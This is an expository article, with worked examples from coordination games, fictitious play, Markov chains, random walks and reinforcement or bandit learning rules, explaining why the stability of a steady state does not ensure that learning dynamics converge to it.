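# Why stability does not guarantee convergence in learning models: counterexamples from Markov chains and games

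## What it means for a steady state to be stable and for learning to converge

A learning model is a rule for how the behaviour of a person, a population or a program changes with experience. Some learning models settle into a steady state, which is a state that the process does not leave once it is exactly there. Others cycle, or wander with no visible pattern. A steady state is stable, roughly, if the process recovers from a small push away from it. Proving that a steady state is stable does not prove that learning will end up there, because the process can run forever without coming near it.

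The difference matters particularly to economists because much of their work predicts behaviour by finding the equilibria of a game. A common defence of this practice is that people will learn to play an equilibrium even if they do not start there. The practice needs some such defence because, as Fudenberg and Levine (2009) point out in *Learning and Equilibrium*, rationality alone does not coordinate players' expectations, so they need not play an equilibrium even when everyone knows that everyone is rational. In experiments, though, play is often much closer to equilibrium after several rounds than in the first. Sandholm (2015) adds in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics* that assuming equilibrium directly means assuming that players fully understand the game and correctly forecast one another's behaviour, which is a strong assumption for a city's commuters choosing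 their routes.

Learning can explain equilibrium only if it converges to one. John Nash's thesis included an adjustment process meant to move a population toward equilibrium, but in many games the process doesn't reach it. General answers are still scarce. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, call the long-run behaviour of learning dynamics one of the most fundamental open questions in game theory, and they disprove a conjecture that would have tied that behaviour neatly to a graph of the players' preferences. *Agentic Markets* (2025), a survey on software agents that set prices and place bids, lists cycles, chaos and convergence to equilibrium among the possible results.

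### Nearby starts and all starts

One equation is enough to show the gap between stability and convergence. Imagine a large population whose members each choose action A or action B and then meet in random pairs. Two people who chose the same action earn 1 each, and two who chose differently earn nothing. Let x be the share of the population choosing A. On average A then earns x and B earns 1 − x. Under the replicator dynamics, a standard model in which people copy actions that pay well, x changes at a rate equal to the payoff gap between A and B multiplied by x(1 − x):

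dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2x − 1)

The right-hand side is zero at 0, 1/2 and 1, so these are the steady states. It is negative between 0 and 1/2, so x falls there, and positive between 1/2 and 1, so x rises there.

The usual definitions of stability go back to Aleksandr Lyapunov. As Sandholm states them, a state y is Lyapunov stable if for every neighbourhood O of y there is a neighbourhood O′ of y such that every path starting in O′ stays in O forever. It is attracting if it has a neighbourhood from which every path converges to y. It is asymptotically stable if it is both. Neither condition implies the other. If nothing ever moves, every state is Lyapunov stable but none is attracting. A state can also be attracting without being Lyapunov stable, if paths that start near it move far away before returning.

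In the example, 0 and 1 are asymptotically stable and 1/2 is not. The right-hand side has slope −1 at 0 and at 1, so a small deviation from either point shrinks roughly like e^(−t). At 1/2 the slope is +1/2, so a small deviation grows.

The equation has an exact solution, in which the ratio (2x − 1)²/(x(1 − x)) grows in proportion to e^t. If the population starts at x = 0.4, x falls to about 0.26 at time 2, 0.036 at time 5 and 0.0003 at time 10. It does not converge to 1, although 1 is asymptotically stable.

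The basin of attraction of a steady state is the set of starting points from which the process converges to it. Here the basin of 1 consists of every x above 1/2, the basin of 0 consists of every x below 1/2, and a population at exactly 1/2 stays there. Global convergence means convergence from every starting point. Asymptotic stability requires convergence only from starting points in some neighbourhood of the steady state, and that neighbourhood can be arbitrarily small.

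That neighbourhood can be very small. Suppose that two people who both choose B earn 99 each instead of 1. The equation becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x)(100x − 99), and the basin of 1 shrinks to the starting points above 0.99. The slope at 1 is still −1, so the rate of recovery near that steady state is the same in both models. A basin that covers half the space therefore cannot be distinguished from one that covers a hundredth of it by examining only the immediate surroundings of the steady state. Golman and Page (2009) show more generally in *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules* that a proof of stability implies nothing about the size of the basin.

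Golman and Page also show that an equilibrium's basin can depend so heavily on the learning rule that it makes little sense to describe the basin without specifying the rule. They compare the replicator dynamics, a model of imitation, with the best-response dynamics, in which a small part of the population is always switching to whichever action currently has the highest payoff. In symmetric games with two actions, both rules give the same basins. For three actions, Golman and Page construct games with two steady states that are stable under both rules, yet the rules lead to different outcomes from all but an arbitrarily small fraction of starting points. This happens because a second-best action can also spread under imitation, and its growth can change which action is best.

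The original equation does converge globally in a weaker sense. Along any path, the quantity x(1 − x) changes at the rate −x(1 − x)(2x − 1)², which is negative except at the three steady states. A quantity that keeps falling until the process reaches a steady state is called a Lyapunov function, and its existence rules out cycles. Every path therefore converges to some steady state, so the equation converges globally to the set of steady states, though not to any single one.

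### Games and their equilibria

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The population above was playing this one, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A pure strategy is a single action, and a mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against what the others do or what the player believes they will do. A Nash equilibrium is a profile of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. It is strict if any such change would lower that player's payoff.

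The game in the table has three Nash equilibria. Two are strict, one where both players choose A and one where both choose B. In the third, each player chooses A or B with equal probability. This equilibrium is not strict, because A and B both earn 1/2 against an opponent who mixes this way, so deviating doesn't change a player's payoff.

The three equilibria correspond to the steady states 1, 0 and 1/2, and their pattern of stability is typical. Sandholm shows that a strict equilibrium which is an isolated steady state is asymptotically stable under a wide family of learning dynamics. The proof uses a payoff deficit, which is how much less the current mix of actions would earn than the equilibrium action if everyone else were at the equilibrium. For the equilibrium in which everyone plays A, the deficit is 1 − x. It falls over time when x is above 1/2 and rises when x is below, so it is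 only a local Lyapunov function. *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (2023) reports that mixed equilibria of coordination games are unstable under a broad set of learning dynamics, but finds exceptions in populations where some people rely on anecdotal evidence.

Convergence is easiest to prove in potential games. A game is a potential game if there is a single function P of all players' actions such that, whenever one player switches action and the others keep theirs, that player's payoff changes by the same amount as P. In the table, the two players always earn the same amount, so their shared payoff serves as P. Route choice on congested roads is a less obvious example.

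Suppose the players of a finite potential game switch actions one at a time, and only to actions that pay them strictly more. Each switch raises the potential P. There are finitely many profiles, so the switching must stop, and it can stop only at a pure Nash equilibrium. Sandholm shows that in large-population potential games, if behaviour changes smoothly and in the direction of higher payoffs, every path approaches the set of steady states. Even in this favourable setting, which equilibrium the players reach depends on where they begin. An isolated equilibrium at a local maximum of the potential is stable even if the potential is higher elsewhere.

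### Fictitious play

The oldest learning rule in game theory is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. It is called fictitious because it was first used as a calculation that players might do in their heads to find an equilibrium without playing the game. Economists now read it as a model of people who play the game repeatedly.

Each player keeps a count κ(s) for every action s of the opponent. The counts start at some non-negative initial weights, not all zero, which stand for opinions held before the first round. After each round the player adds 1 to the count of the action that the opponent has just played. The belief that the opponent will play s next is that action's share of the total:

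belief in s = κ(s) / (sum of κ over all the opponent's actions)

The player then chooses a best response to this belief. If the initial weights add up to W, the observation in round t moves the belief a fraction 1/(W + t) of the way towards what the player has just seen. The steps therefore get smaller over time. Stochastic approximation, the main technique for analysing noisy versions of the rule, depends on this feature.

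With the same payoff table, suppose both players start with weights of 2 on A and 3 on B. Each believes that the other will play A with probability 0.4, so each plays B. The probability they assign to A then falls to 2/6, then to 2/7, and after n rounds it is 2/(5 + n). Both players therefore choose B forever and never play the equilibrium in which both choose A, though it is strict and pays them the same.

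*Learning in Games* (Ozdaglar, 2005) gives short proofs of two facts about the rule. First, if play settles on one pure profile, that profile is a Nash equilibrium, because beliefs come to concentrate on it and each player is still choosing a best response. Second, if the players ever play a strict equilibrium, they repeat it in every later round. Each player's equilibrium action was already a best response to the old belief, and it is the only best response to the opponent's equilibrium action. The next belief is an average of these two, so the equilibrium action is the only best response to it as well. This second fact is a strong form of stability, but it does not establish whether the players ever reach a strict equilibrium.

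In fictitious play, each player assumes that the opponent draws actions from a fixed distribution, which is wrong because the opponent is also learning. Fudenberg and Levine defend the assumption as a reasonable first hypothesis, but they do not expect people to keep it when it obviously fails, for instance when play cycles rapidly.

### Four senses of convergence

The phrase "learning converges" is ambiguous because it could refer to the convergence of at least four different things, and in a given model one can converge while another does not.

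The most demanding form of convergence requires the players to repeat the same profile of actions forever after some round. Players who randomise cannot be expected to do this, because their actions vary even when their probabilities stay fixed. Fudenberg and Kreps (1992), in *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, therefore ask whether intended behaviour converges, meaning the probabilities with which players choose their actions in each round.

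A second quantity that might converge is the frequency of past actions. A player who alternates between A and B never settles on an action, but the frequency of A approaches one half. In fictitious play, the believed probability of A also approaches one half, because the initial weights matter less and less. Early work on fictitious play counted this as convergence to a mixed equilibrium. Fudenberg and Kreps object that the strategies people choose may not be converging, and that the actions of players who choose independently can be correlated over time. Frequencies can also fail to converge. If a player chooses A once, B twice, A four times, B eight times and so on, the frequency of A keeps swinging between roughly one third and two thirds.

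Many theorems instead concern the distance to the set of equilibria. Swenson, Kar and Xavier (2015), in *Strong Convergence to Mixed Equilibria in Fictitious Play*, call convergence weak when the distance from the frequencies to the set of Nash equilibria goes to zero, and strong when the distance from the period-by-period strategies to that set goes to zero. Either can happen while behaviour keeps changing, if the set is large enough. For example, in a game where no player's action affects their own payoff, every profile is a Nash equilibrium, so the distance is zero from the first round whatever the players do.

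Finally, when the process is random, the probability distribution over its states can converge. Consider a program that starts at A and, in each period, switches to the other action with probability 1/10. The probability of finding it at A after n periods is 1/2 + (1/2)(0.8)^n, which is about 0.55 after ten periods and tends to one half. If the probability is one half, it stays there, so half and half is a stationary distribution. Fudenberg and Levine call this an invariant distribution and describe it as a generalisation of a steady state. The program keeps switching between A and B forever, even though the distribution converges.

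## Small Markov chains that never settle in their steady state

The program that switches between A and B with probability 1/10 is a simple Markov chain, which means that its next state depends only on its present state. To specify a Markov chain, one lists its states and gives, for every pair of states x and y, the transition probability P(x, y) of being at y in the next period when the chain is at x now. If μ(x) is the probability of finding the chain at x in one period, the probability of finding it at y in the next is

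μ′(y) = sum over all x of μ(x) P(x, y)

"Steady state" can mean either an absorbing state or a stationary distribution. An absorbing state x is one that the chain never leaves, so P(x, x) = 1. A stationary distribution, such as half and half for that program, is a set of probabilities μ for which μ′ = μ. Every absorbing state gives a stationary distribution that puts probability 1 on that state. Other stationary distributions spread the probability over several states.

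### A distribution that settles while the state keeps switching

Suppose now that the program switches from A to B with probability 0.1 and from B to A with probability 0.2. Levin and Peres's standard textbook, *Markov Chains and Mixing Times*, introduces this kind of chain with the example of a frog that lives on two lily pads, each with a different biased coin. Every morning the frog tosses the coin on its current pad to decide whether to jump to the other.

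In a stationary distribution π, as much probability must flow from A to B as from B to A, so 0.1π(A) = 0.2π(B). The two probabilities add up to 1, which gives π(A) = 2/3 and π(B) = 1/3.

To see whether the chain approaches this distribution, let a(t) be the probability that the program is at A in period t. Then a(t + 1) = 0.9a(t) + 0.2(1 − a(t)), and subtracting 2/3 from both sides gives

a(t + 1) − 2/3 = 0.7 (a(t) − 2/3)

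The error therefore shrinks in proportion to 0.7^t from any starting point. The probability that the program is at A is 0.9 after one period and 0.676 after ten if it starts at A, and 0.2 after one period and 0.648 after ten if it starts at B.

The program itself never settles. A visit to A lasts ten periods on average and a visit to B lasts five, so in the long run the program switches about 133 times in every 1,000 periods. The probability of staying for the next n periods is 0.9^n at A and 0.8^n at B. Both go to zero as n grows, so with probability 1 the program switches infinitely often.

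If the probability of leaving A were zero, A would be absorbing, and a program that started at B would reach A after five periods on average and stay there. With a probability of 0.001 instead, the program would spend 99.5% of its time at A in the long run but would still leave again and again, as happens in games where rare mistakes keep the players moving.

The convergence of the distribution is an instance of a general theorem with two conditions. A chain is irreducible if it can get from every state to every other state, in one step or several. The period of a state is the greatest common divisor of the numbers of steps in which the chain can return to it, and a chain is aperiodic if every state has period 1. A state at which the chain can stay put has period 1, because a return in one step is possible. The Markov convergence theorem is that a finite, irreducible, aperiodic chain has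 exactly one stationary distribution π and converges to it from every starting state. More precisely, there are constants C and α, with α below 1, such that for every starting state x, every set of states S and every t,

|Prob(the chain is in S after t steps, starting from x) − π(S)| ≤ C α^t

Levin and Peres's proof uses the fact that, for some number r, such a chain can go from any state to any state in exactly r steps. Whatever the starting state, one can then treat each block of r steps as ending in a fresh draw from π with some fixed probability δ. The starting state still matters after k blocks only if none of them produced a fresh draw, which has probability (1 − δ)^k.

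For the two-state program, r is 1 and δ is 0.3. The program is the same Markov chain as one that keeps its state with probability 0.7 in each period and otherwise redraws it, choosing A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. Both leave A with probability 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1 and leave B with probability 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2.

*Introduction to Probability* (Grinstead and Snell, 1997) models the weather in the Land of Oz as a Markov chain with three states. Each day's weather is random, with probabilities that depend on the weather the day before, and a nice day is never followed by another nice day. Whatever the weather is today, the probabilities for six days ahead are 0.4 for rain, 0.2 for nice weather and 0.4 for snow, to three decimal places. The forecast has converged by then, but the weather keeps changing from day to day.

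### Two players who always miss each other

The next chain comes from the matching game in the earlier payoff table, in which two players earn 1 each if their actions agree and nothing if they differ. In every round, both players simultaneously choose the best response to the other's previous action, which is to copy it.

| Profile now | Row's best response | Column's best response | Next profile |
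|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | A | A | (A, A) |
| (A, B) | B | A | (B, A) |
| (B, A) | A | B | (A, B) |
| (B, B) | B | B | (B, B) |

The strict equilibria (A, A) and (B, B) are absorbing. But if the players start at (A, B), they alternate between (A, B) and (B, A) forever, because each player keeps switching to the action the other is giving up.

Because there are only four states, (A, A) has a neighbourhood that contains only itself, so it is trivially asymptotically stable. A more demanding test is whether the players return to (A, A) after a mistake. If one player mistakenly plays B, the profile becomes (A, B) and the players alternate from then on, earning nothing in any round. Players who respond at the same time can therefore fail to return to a strict equilibrium after one of them deviates once.

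A closed class is a set of states that a chain cannot leave and within which every state can reach every other. In the matching game, each of the two absorbing states is a closed class, and the states (A, B) and (B, A) together form a third. Levin and Peres prove that a finite chain has exactly one stationary distribution if and only if it has exactly one closed class. The matching game therefore has many stationary distributions, one for each closed class and every mixture of these three.

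The stationary distribution of the alternating pair gives (A, B) and (B, A) probability 1/2 each. If the chain starts with these probabilities, the two states swap equal probabilities at each step, so the distribution stays the same. If it starts at (A, B) for certain, the probability of finding it there alternates between 1 and 0 and never gets closer to 1/2.

The formula for the two-state program shows why. If the switching probabilities are p and q, the error is multiplied by 1 − p − q each period. This factor lies strictly between −1 and 1 unless both probabilities are 0 or both are 1. In the alternating pair both are 1, so the factor is −1 and the error changes sign without shrinking. With p = 0.95 and q = 0.7, the factor is −0.65, so the error still changes sign every period but shrinks toward zero.

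The convergence theorem does not apply to the alternating pair, which is finite and irreducible but not aperiodic. The chain can return to (A, B) only after an even number of steps, so its period is 2. A chain with random moves can also be periodic. In the Ehrenfest model of gas diffusion, two urns hold four balls in total, and at each step a randomly chosen ball moves to the other urn. The number of balls in the first urn is random, but it alternates between odd and even, so its distribution cannot converge when the starting number is known.

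The fraction of time that a finite irreducible chain spends in each state converges to that state's stationary probability even if the chain is periodic, as Weber (2011) explains in *Markov Chains*, a set of Cambridge lecture notes. This probability equals 1 divided by the average time between visits to the state. The players return to (A, B) every second round, so they spend half their time there. The stationary distribution correctly describes their long-run averages, even though the probabilities for each round never approach it.

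Levin and Peres fix periodicity by tossing a fair coin before each step and letting the chain move only if the coin lands heads. They call this a lazy version of the chain. For the alternating pair, both switching probabilities become 1/2, so the factor 1 − p − q becomes 0 and the distribution reaches (1/2, 1/2) after one period. The distribution now converges, but the players still don't coordinate. A single coin governs both of them, so they either switch together or stay put together, and they never match.

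Separate coins do help the players coordinate. Suppose that each player independently reconsiders with probability r in each round and otherwise repeats the previous action. From (A, B), the players match in the next round if exactly one of them reconsiders, which happens with probability 2r(1 − r). They therefore eventually coordinate with probability 1 for any r strictly between 0 and 1. If r is 1/2, the probability of matching in each round is 1/2, and they match after two rounds on average. If r is 0.9, that probability is 0.18, and they are still mismatched after ten rounds with probability about 0.14. If the players instead move one at a time, they match at once, because the first to move copies the other.

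### A gambler's walk with two absorbing ends

The two kinds of coin have different effects because only separate coins let the chain reach an absorbing state from (A, B). The absorption criterion is that a finite chain reaches an absorbing state with probability 1 from every starting state exactly when every state can reach an absorbing state in some number of steps.

A chain that starts in a state with no route to an absorbing state will never reach one, which proves one half of the criterion. Grinstead and Snell prove the other half by taking the shortest route from each state to an absorbing state and letting m be the length of the longest of these routes. Within m steps, the chain has a positive probability of absorption from every state. Because there are finitely many states, the probability of avoiding absorption for m steps is at most some number p below 1, wherever the chain starts.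 The probability of avoiding it is then at most p² for 2m steps and p³ for 3m steps, and it approaches zero as the number of steps grows.

A gambler bets 1 on a fair coin each round and stops on reaching 0 or 10. The states 0 and 10 are absorbing, and every other state can reach both of them. From any other state, the gambler has at least a 1/16 chance of stopping within five rounds, since even from 5, five wins or losses in a row are enough. The probability of still playing after 500 rounds is therefore at most (15/16)^100, or about 0.0016, and the true probability is far smaller.

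The criterion does not determine where the gambler will stop. Let h(k) be the probability of stopping at 10 when the gambler has k. After one round the gambler has k − 1 or k + 1 with equal probability, so

h(k) = ½ h(k − 1) + ½ h(k + 1)

So h rises by the same amount at every step from 0 to 10. Since h(0) = 0 and h(10) = 1, each rise is 0.1, and h(k) = k/10. A gambler who starts with 3 ends at 10 with probability 0.3 and at 0 with probability 0.7. The same method, adding 1 to the equation for the round just played, gives an average of k(10 − k) rounds, or 21 from a start of 3.

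The gambler's starting point determines only the probability of each outcome, whereas in the population model with basins of attraction on either side of 1/2, it determined the outcome itself. A gambler who has 9, one step away from the absorbing state at 10, still ends at 0 with probability 0.1. The process converges with certainty to the set of absorbing states, but from any state between 0 and 10 it can end at either one.

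The amounts from 1 to 9 are transient states, meaning that a chain at one of them has a positive probability of never returning to it. From 3, a win takes the gambler to 4, and the chance of then returning to 3 before reaching 10 is 6/7. A loss takes the gambler to 2, and the chance of then returning to 3 before reaching 0 is 2/3. The overall probability of return is the average of the two, about 0.76. Each visit to 3 is therefore the last with probability of about 0.24, so a gambler who starts with 3 holds 3 about 4.2 times on average, counting the start. A state is recurrent if the chain is certain to return to it. Weber proves that every state in a finite closed class is recurrent, so a chain that enters such a class visits all its states infinitely often.

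The gambler's walk is finite but not irreducible, because it can't get from 0 to 10 or from 10 to 0. Its distribution converges to a limit that depends on where the walk starts. If it starts at 3, the limit puts probability 0.7 on 0 and 0.3 on 10. If it starts at 8, the limit puts 0.2 on 0 and 0.8 on 10. Both limits are stationary, as is any other distribution that puts all its probability on 0 and 10.

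The walk converges to 10 from every starting point if 0 is no longer absorbing. Suppose a gambler who is down to 0 receives 1 in the next round and plays on. Every state can then reach 10, which is now the only absorbing state, so by the criterion the gambler gets there with probability 1. The average time from 3 rises from 21 rounds to 91, because the gambler can no longer stop by going broke.

A finite chain always ends up in one of its closed classes. It fails to reach an absorbing state only if it enters a closed class with more than one state, as the two mismatched players do. One can look for such classes in larger games by drawing a best-response graph, whose arrows show how players would switch between profiles.

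### A walk that drifts away from its only steady state

Infinite chains can miss an absorbing state in another way. Suppose a walk on the states 0, 1, 2, ... stops at 0, and from any other state goes up by 1 with probability 0.6 and down by 1 with probability 0.4. It can reach 0 from any state n by taking n steps down in a row. State 0 forms the only closed class, and the only stationary distribution puts all its probability there. Even so, a walk that starts above 0 may never reach it, so the absorption criterion does not extend to infinite chains.

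To find the true probability, first put a second absorbing state at some height N, and let h(k) be the probability of reaching 0 before N from k. Then

h(k) = 0.6 h(k + 1) + 0.4 h(k − 1)

which one can rearrange as

h(k) − h(k + 1) = (2/3) (h(k − 1) − h(k))

In other words, h falls as k rises, and each drop is two thirds of the one before. If the first drop, from h(0) to h(1), is d, the first k drops add up to d(1 + 2/3 + … + (2/3)^(k−1)) = 3d(1 − (2/3)^k). Since h(0) = 1 and h(N) = 0, all N drops together must add up to 1, so 3d = 1/(1 − (2/3)^N). This gives

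h(k) = ((2/3)^k − (2/3)^N) / (1 − (2/3)^N)

Now let N grow. Any path that reaches 0 does so in finitely many steps and therefore climbs only to a finite height, so the probability of reaching 0 before N approaches the probability of ever reaching 0. The term (2/3)^N vanishes, and what remains is

probability of ever reaching 0 from k = (2/3)^k

Starting from 5, the chain reaches 0 before it reaches 10 with probability 0.116, and before it reaches 20 with probability 0.1314. The probability that it ever reaches 0 is 32/243, or about 0.1317. The other 87% of paths never reach 0, which is the only steady state.

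Determining d required the upper boundary. Without it, the equation has infinitely many solutions, including h(k) = 1 for every k. Weber deals with the unbounded walk directly by proving that the probabilities of ever reaching a state are the smallest non-negative solution of such equations. Here that solution is (2/3)^k.

Grinstead and Snell's proof of the absorption criterion considers the shortest route from each state to an absorbing state and uses the length of the longest of these routes. The proof fails for this walk because the shortest route from k takes k steps, so there is no longest one. The probability of escape also has no upper bound below 1 that holds for every state. From k it is 1 − (2/3)^k, which is 0.33 for k = 1, 0.98 for k = 10, and approaches 1 as k grows.

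Every state above 0 is transient, so the probability that the walk is at any given one of them goes to zero. In a finite chain, the total probability of being at a transient state would also go to zero. Here the total can stay near 0.87 forever, because the probability spreads over higher and higher states.

The walk escapes because it rises by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per step on average. Sigman (2009) applies the same calculation to an insurance company whose reserve rises or falls by 1 each day. If the company gains on average, its probability of going broke is below 1 and shrinks as its initial reserve grows. If it loses or breaks even on average, it is certain to go broke eventually. Reversing the drift is therefore one way to make convergence to 0 certain. If the walk steps up with probability 0.4 and down with probability 0.6, it takes 25 steps on average to reach 0 from 5.

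Another way is to make the chain finite by adding a ceiling at N, where the walk stays whenever it would have risen further. The absorption criterion then applies, so the walk reaches 0 with probability 1 even though it still drifts upwards. But getting there from 5 takes roughly 13 × 1.5^N steps on average, which is about 730 steps with a ceiling at 10, 43,000 at 20, and 8 billion at 50. For most practical purposes, a walk with a ceiling at 50 behaves like the one with no ceiling, even though the criterion guarantees convergence only when there is a ceiling.

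Infinite state spaces are common in models of learning. In fictitious play, for example, the players' counts of past actions grow in every round. A Markov chain that uses these counts as its states has infinitely many states, so neither the convergence theorem nor the absorption criterion applies to it.

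## A single learner who settles on the worse option

The two players who always miss each other fail because each responds to the other. A learner with no opponent can also end up in the wrong steady state. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between action A, which always gives a payoff of 0.8, and action B, which always gives 0.5. The person doesn't know these payoffs in advance and sees only the payoff of the action they choose.

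### Reinforcement with a constant step

The economist John Cross proposed a simple rule for such a person in 1973. The person chooses at random, with some probability for each action. If the chosen action had probability x and pays u, a number between 0 and 1, its new probability is

x + γu(1 − x)

and the probability of every other action is multiplied by 1 − γu. The constant γ, also between 0 and 1, is the step size. Any action that pays something becomes more likely, even if another action would have paid more. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, study a version of this rule, whose roots are in the psychology of Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller in the 1950s.

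Let γ be 0.5, and let x be the probability of A, starting at 1/2. Each choice of A moves x 40% of the way to 1, and each choice of B multiplies x by 0.75. After t choices of B in a row, x is therefore 0.5 × 0.75^t. The probability that the person chooses B in every period, forever, is

(1 − 0.5)(1 − 0.5 × 0.75)(1 − 0.5 × 0.75²) … ≈ 0.09

This infinite product is positive because the chances of trying A shrink fast enough that their sum is finite, equal to 2. After ten choices of B in a row, the probability of ever trying A is about 0.11.

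Other people try A and settle on B anyway. To count them, note first that every path converges to x = 0 or x = 1. On average x rises from each period to the next, and a bounded quantity that rises on average converges with probability 1. It cannot converge to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because every choice moves x by a quarter of its value or by 40% of its distance from 1. Now let h(x) be the probability of ending at B from x. As with the gambler's walk, looking one period ahead gives an equation:

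h(x) = x h(0.4 + 0.6x) + (1 − x) h(0.75x)

with h(0) = 1 and h(1) = 0. Solving it numerically gives h(1/2) ≈ 0.19. Almost one person in five settles on the worse action, and about half of these people never try the better one. The payoffs are not random, so the only luck involved is in the person's own choices.

### What the averaged motion leaves out

The average motion of x points the other way. With probability x the person chooses A and x rises by 0.4(1 − x). With probability 1 − x the person chooses B and x falls by 0.25x. The expected change is therefore 0.15x(1 − x), which is γ times 0.3x(1 − x). If each period counts as a length of time γ, the averaged motion is

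dx/dt = 0.3x(1 − x)

This is the replicator equation, used earlier to describe imitation in a large population. For any number of actions, the probability of action i changes at the rate xᵢ(uᵢ − ū), where uᵢ is the action's payoff and ū is the average payoff at the current probabilities. In the example, x, the probability of A, rises whenever it is between 0 and 1, so it approaches 1 from any starting point in that range. Starting at 1/2, x passes 0.99 at time 15.3, or after about 31 periods when γ is 0.5.

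The learner can converge to x = 0 even though this is an unstable steady state of the equation. Suppose x is 0.01. In the next period it rises by 0.0015 on average, but this average combines a 1% chance of a jump to 0.406 with a 99% chance of a fall to 0.0075. The probability of ever choosing A from here is at most 0.01/(1 − 0.75), or 4%. More than 96% of learners who get this close to 0 therefore converge to it.

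This is consistent with Börgers and Sarin's theorem that the rule converges to the replicator equation, because the theorem concerns the limit as γ goes to zero. For a fixed length of time T, the probability that the path over the first T/γ periods stays close to the solution of the equation approaches 1 as γ shrinks. As Fudenberg and Levine stress, this holds only over finite horizons. If γ is fixed and the number of periods grows without limit, the rule and the equation can behave differently. In matching pennies, where one player wants to match and the other wants to differ, two players who follow the rule eventually lock into a fixed pair of actions, which never happens under the replicator equation.

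With a single learner, a small γ does make failure unlikely. At γ = 0.1, the probability of never trying A in the example is about 8 in a million. *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?* (Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès, 2004) derives bounds for a version with random payoffs. In that version, investors divide a fund between two traders. Each day they check one trader, chosen with a probability equal to that trader's share of the fund. If that trader's results for the day are outstanding, the trader receives a fraction γ of the other's share. Otherwise, nothing changes.

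Suppose trader A does outstandingly on 80% of days and trader B on 50%. The averaged equation is again dx/dt = 0.3x(1 − x), where x is A's share. If the success rates are p_A and p_B, with p_A larger, Lamberton and colleagues prove that the probability of the whole fund ending up with B lies between

(1 − x)^(1/(p_B γ)) and 2p_A γ(1/x − 1) / ((p_A − p_B)(1 − γ)²)

When the shares start equal, the lower bound is 1/16 at γ = 0.5. The upper bound is about 0.054 at γ = 0.01 and 0.005 at γ = 0.001. A smaller γ is safer but slows learning. At γ = 0.001, the averaged motion takes about 15,000 days to raise A's share from 0.5 to 0.99.

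### Steps that shrink at the right rate

The steps could instead start large and shrink over time, but they must shrink fast enough. Suppose the step on day n is γₙ and the investors check only B. After n days, A's share is on average its starting value times (1 − p_B γ₁)(1 − p_B γ₂) … (1 − p_B γₙ). If these shares have a finite sum over all days, there is a positive probability that the investors never check A, as with a constant step.

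With γₙ = C/(n + C), the shares fall in proportion to n^(−C p_B), and their sum is finite when C is greater than 1/p_B. Lamberton and colleagues prove that the whole fund goes to the better trader with probability 1 if C is at most 1/p_B, which is 2 in the example, and can go to the worse one if C is larger. It can also go to the worse one if the steps shrink more slowly than 1/n, such as 1/√n. C = 1 is always safe because p_B is a success rate and cannot exceed 1. But *How fast is the bandit?* explains that a larger C gives faster convergence until it makes the rule fallible. Investors who don't know p_B therefore cannot choose the fastest safe value.

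The cumulative rule of Laslier, Topol and Walliser (2001), in *A behavioral learning process in games*, adjusts its steps without this knowledge. The person keeps a score for each action, starting from some positive number, and adds every payoff to the score of the action that earned it. The probability of each action is its share of the total score. If A and B have scores a and b, and A is chosen and pays u, its probability rises from x to

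(a + u)/(a + b + u) = x + u(1 − x)/(a + b + u)

This is Cross's rule with a step of 1/(a + b + u), which shrinks as the scores grow. While the person in the original example keeps choosing B, the total score grows by 0.5 per period, so the step is roughly 2/t, which is at the cut-off of C = 2.

Suppose both scores start at 1. After t choices of B, the probability of choosing B again is (1 + 0.5t)/(2 + 0.5t), or (t + 2)/(t + 4). Multiplying these for the first n periods, almost everything cancels, and the probability of choosing only B is

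6 / ((n + 2)(n + 3))

It is 0.038 after ten periods and 0.0006 after a hundred, and it tends to zero. Fudenberg and Levine give the general argument. An action's score never falls below its starting value, and the total score grows at most linearly, so the probability of the action in period t is at least α/(β + δt) for some positive constants. The sum of these probabilities from any period onward is infinite, so with probability 1 the person tries every action infinitely often.

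The last step is to show that the person comes to prefer A. The person chooses A with probability a/(a + b), and doing so raises log a by about 0.8/a, so log a rises by about 0.8/(a + b) per period on average. Similarly, log b rises by about 0.5/(a + b), so log(a/b) rises by about 0.3/(a + b). Since a + b is at most 2 + 0.8t, these gains add up to infinity, like the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ….

Random variation cannot cancel this gain. The kth choice of A changes log a by roughly 1/k, and the same is true of B and log b. The squares of these changes have a finite sum, so the total random deviation of log(a/b) from its expected path converges to a finite value. The ratio a/b therefore grows without limit, and the probability of A tends to 1.

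Laslier and colleagues prove convergence to the best action for random payoffs too. Some of their proofs for games had a gap, which Hopkins and Posch (2003) identified and closed in *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning*. The proofs relied on a theorem that a random process cannot converge to an unstable steady state, but that theorem applies only if the process is still random at the steady state. When the probability of A is 0, the person always chooses B, so the process is no longer random. This lack of randomness also makes a constant step dangerous.

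Hopkins and Posch also point out that medical statisticians had arrived at the same rule independently. In their design, an urn contains balls of a different colour for each treatment, each new patient receives the treatment whose colour is drawn, and every success adds another ball of that colour. In the long run, almost all patients receive the treatment with the highest success rate. Convergence can be slow, though. In the example with payoffs of 0.8 and 0.5, the odds of choosing B eventually fall in proportion to t^(−3/8), so the number of periods must grow more than sixfold for the odds to halve.

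### Learners who see the payoffs they missed

Cross's rule can fail because the learner finds out nothing about an action without trying it. Under the exponential weights algorithm, the learner also sees the payoffs that the other actions would have given. The learner assigns each action a positive weight and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. After each period, the learner multiplies each action's weight by e^(ηu), where η is the learning rate and u is the payoff that the action gave or would have given. If A always yields 0.8 and the other action always yields 0.5, the odds of choosing A are multiplied by e^(0.3η) every period, whichever action was chosen, so the learner always converges to A.

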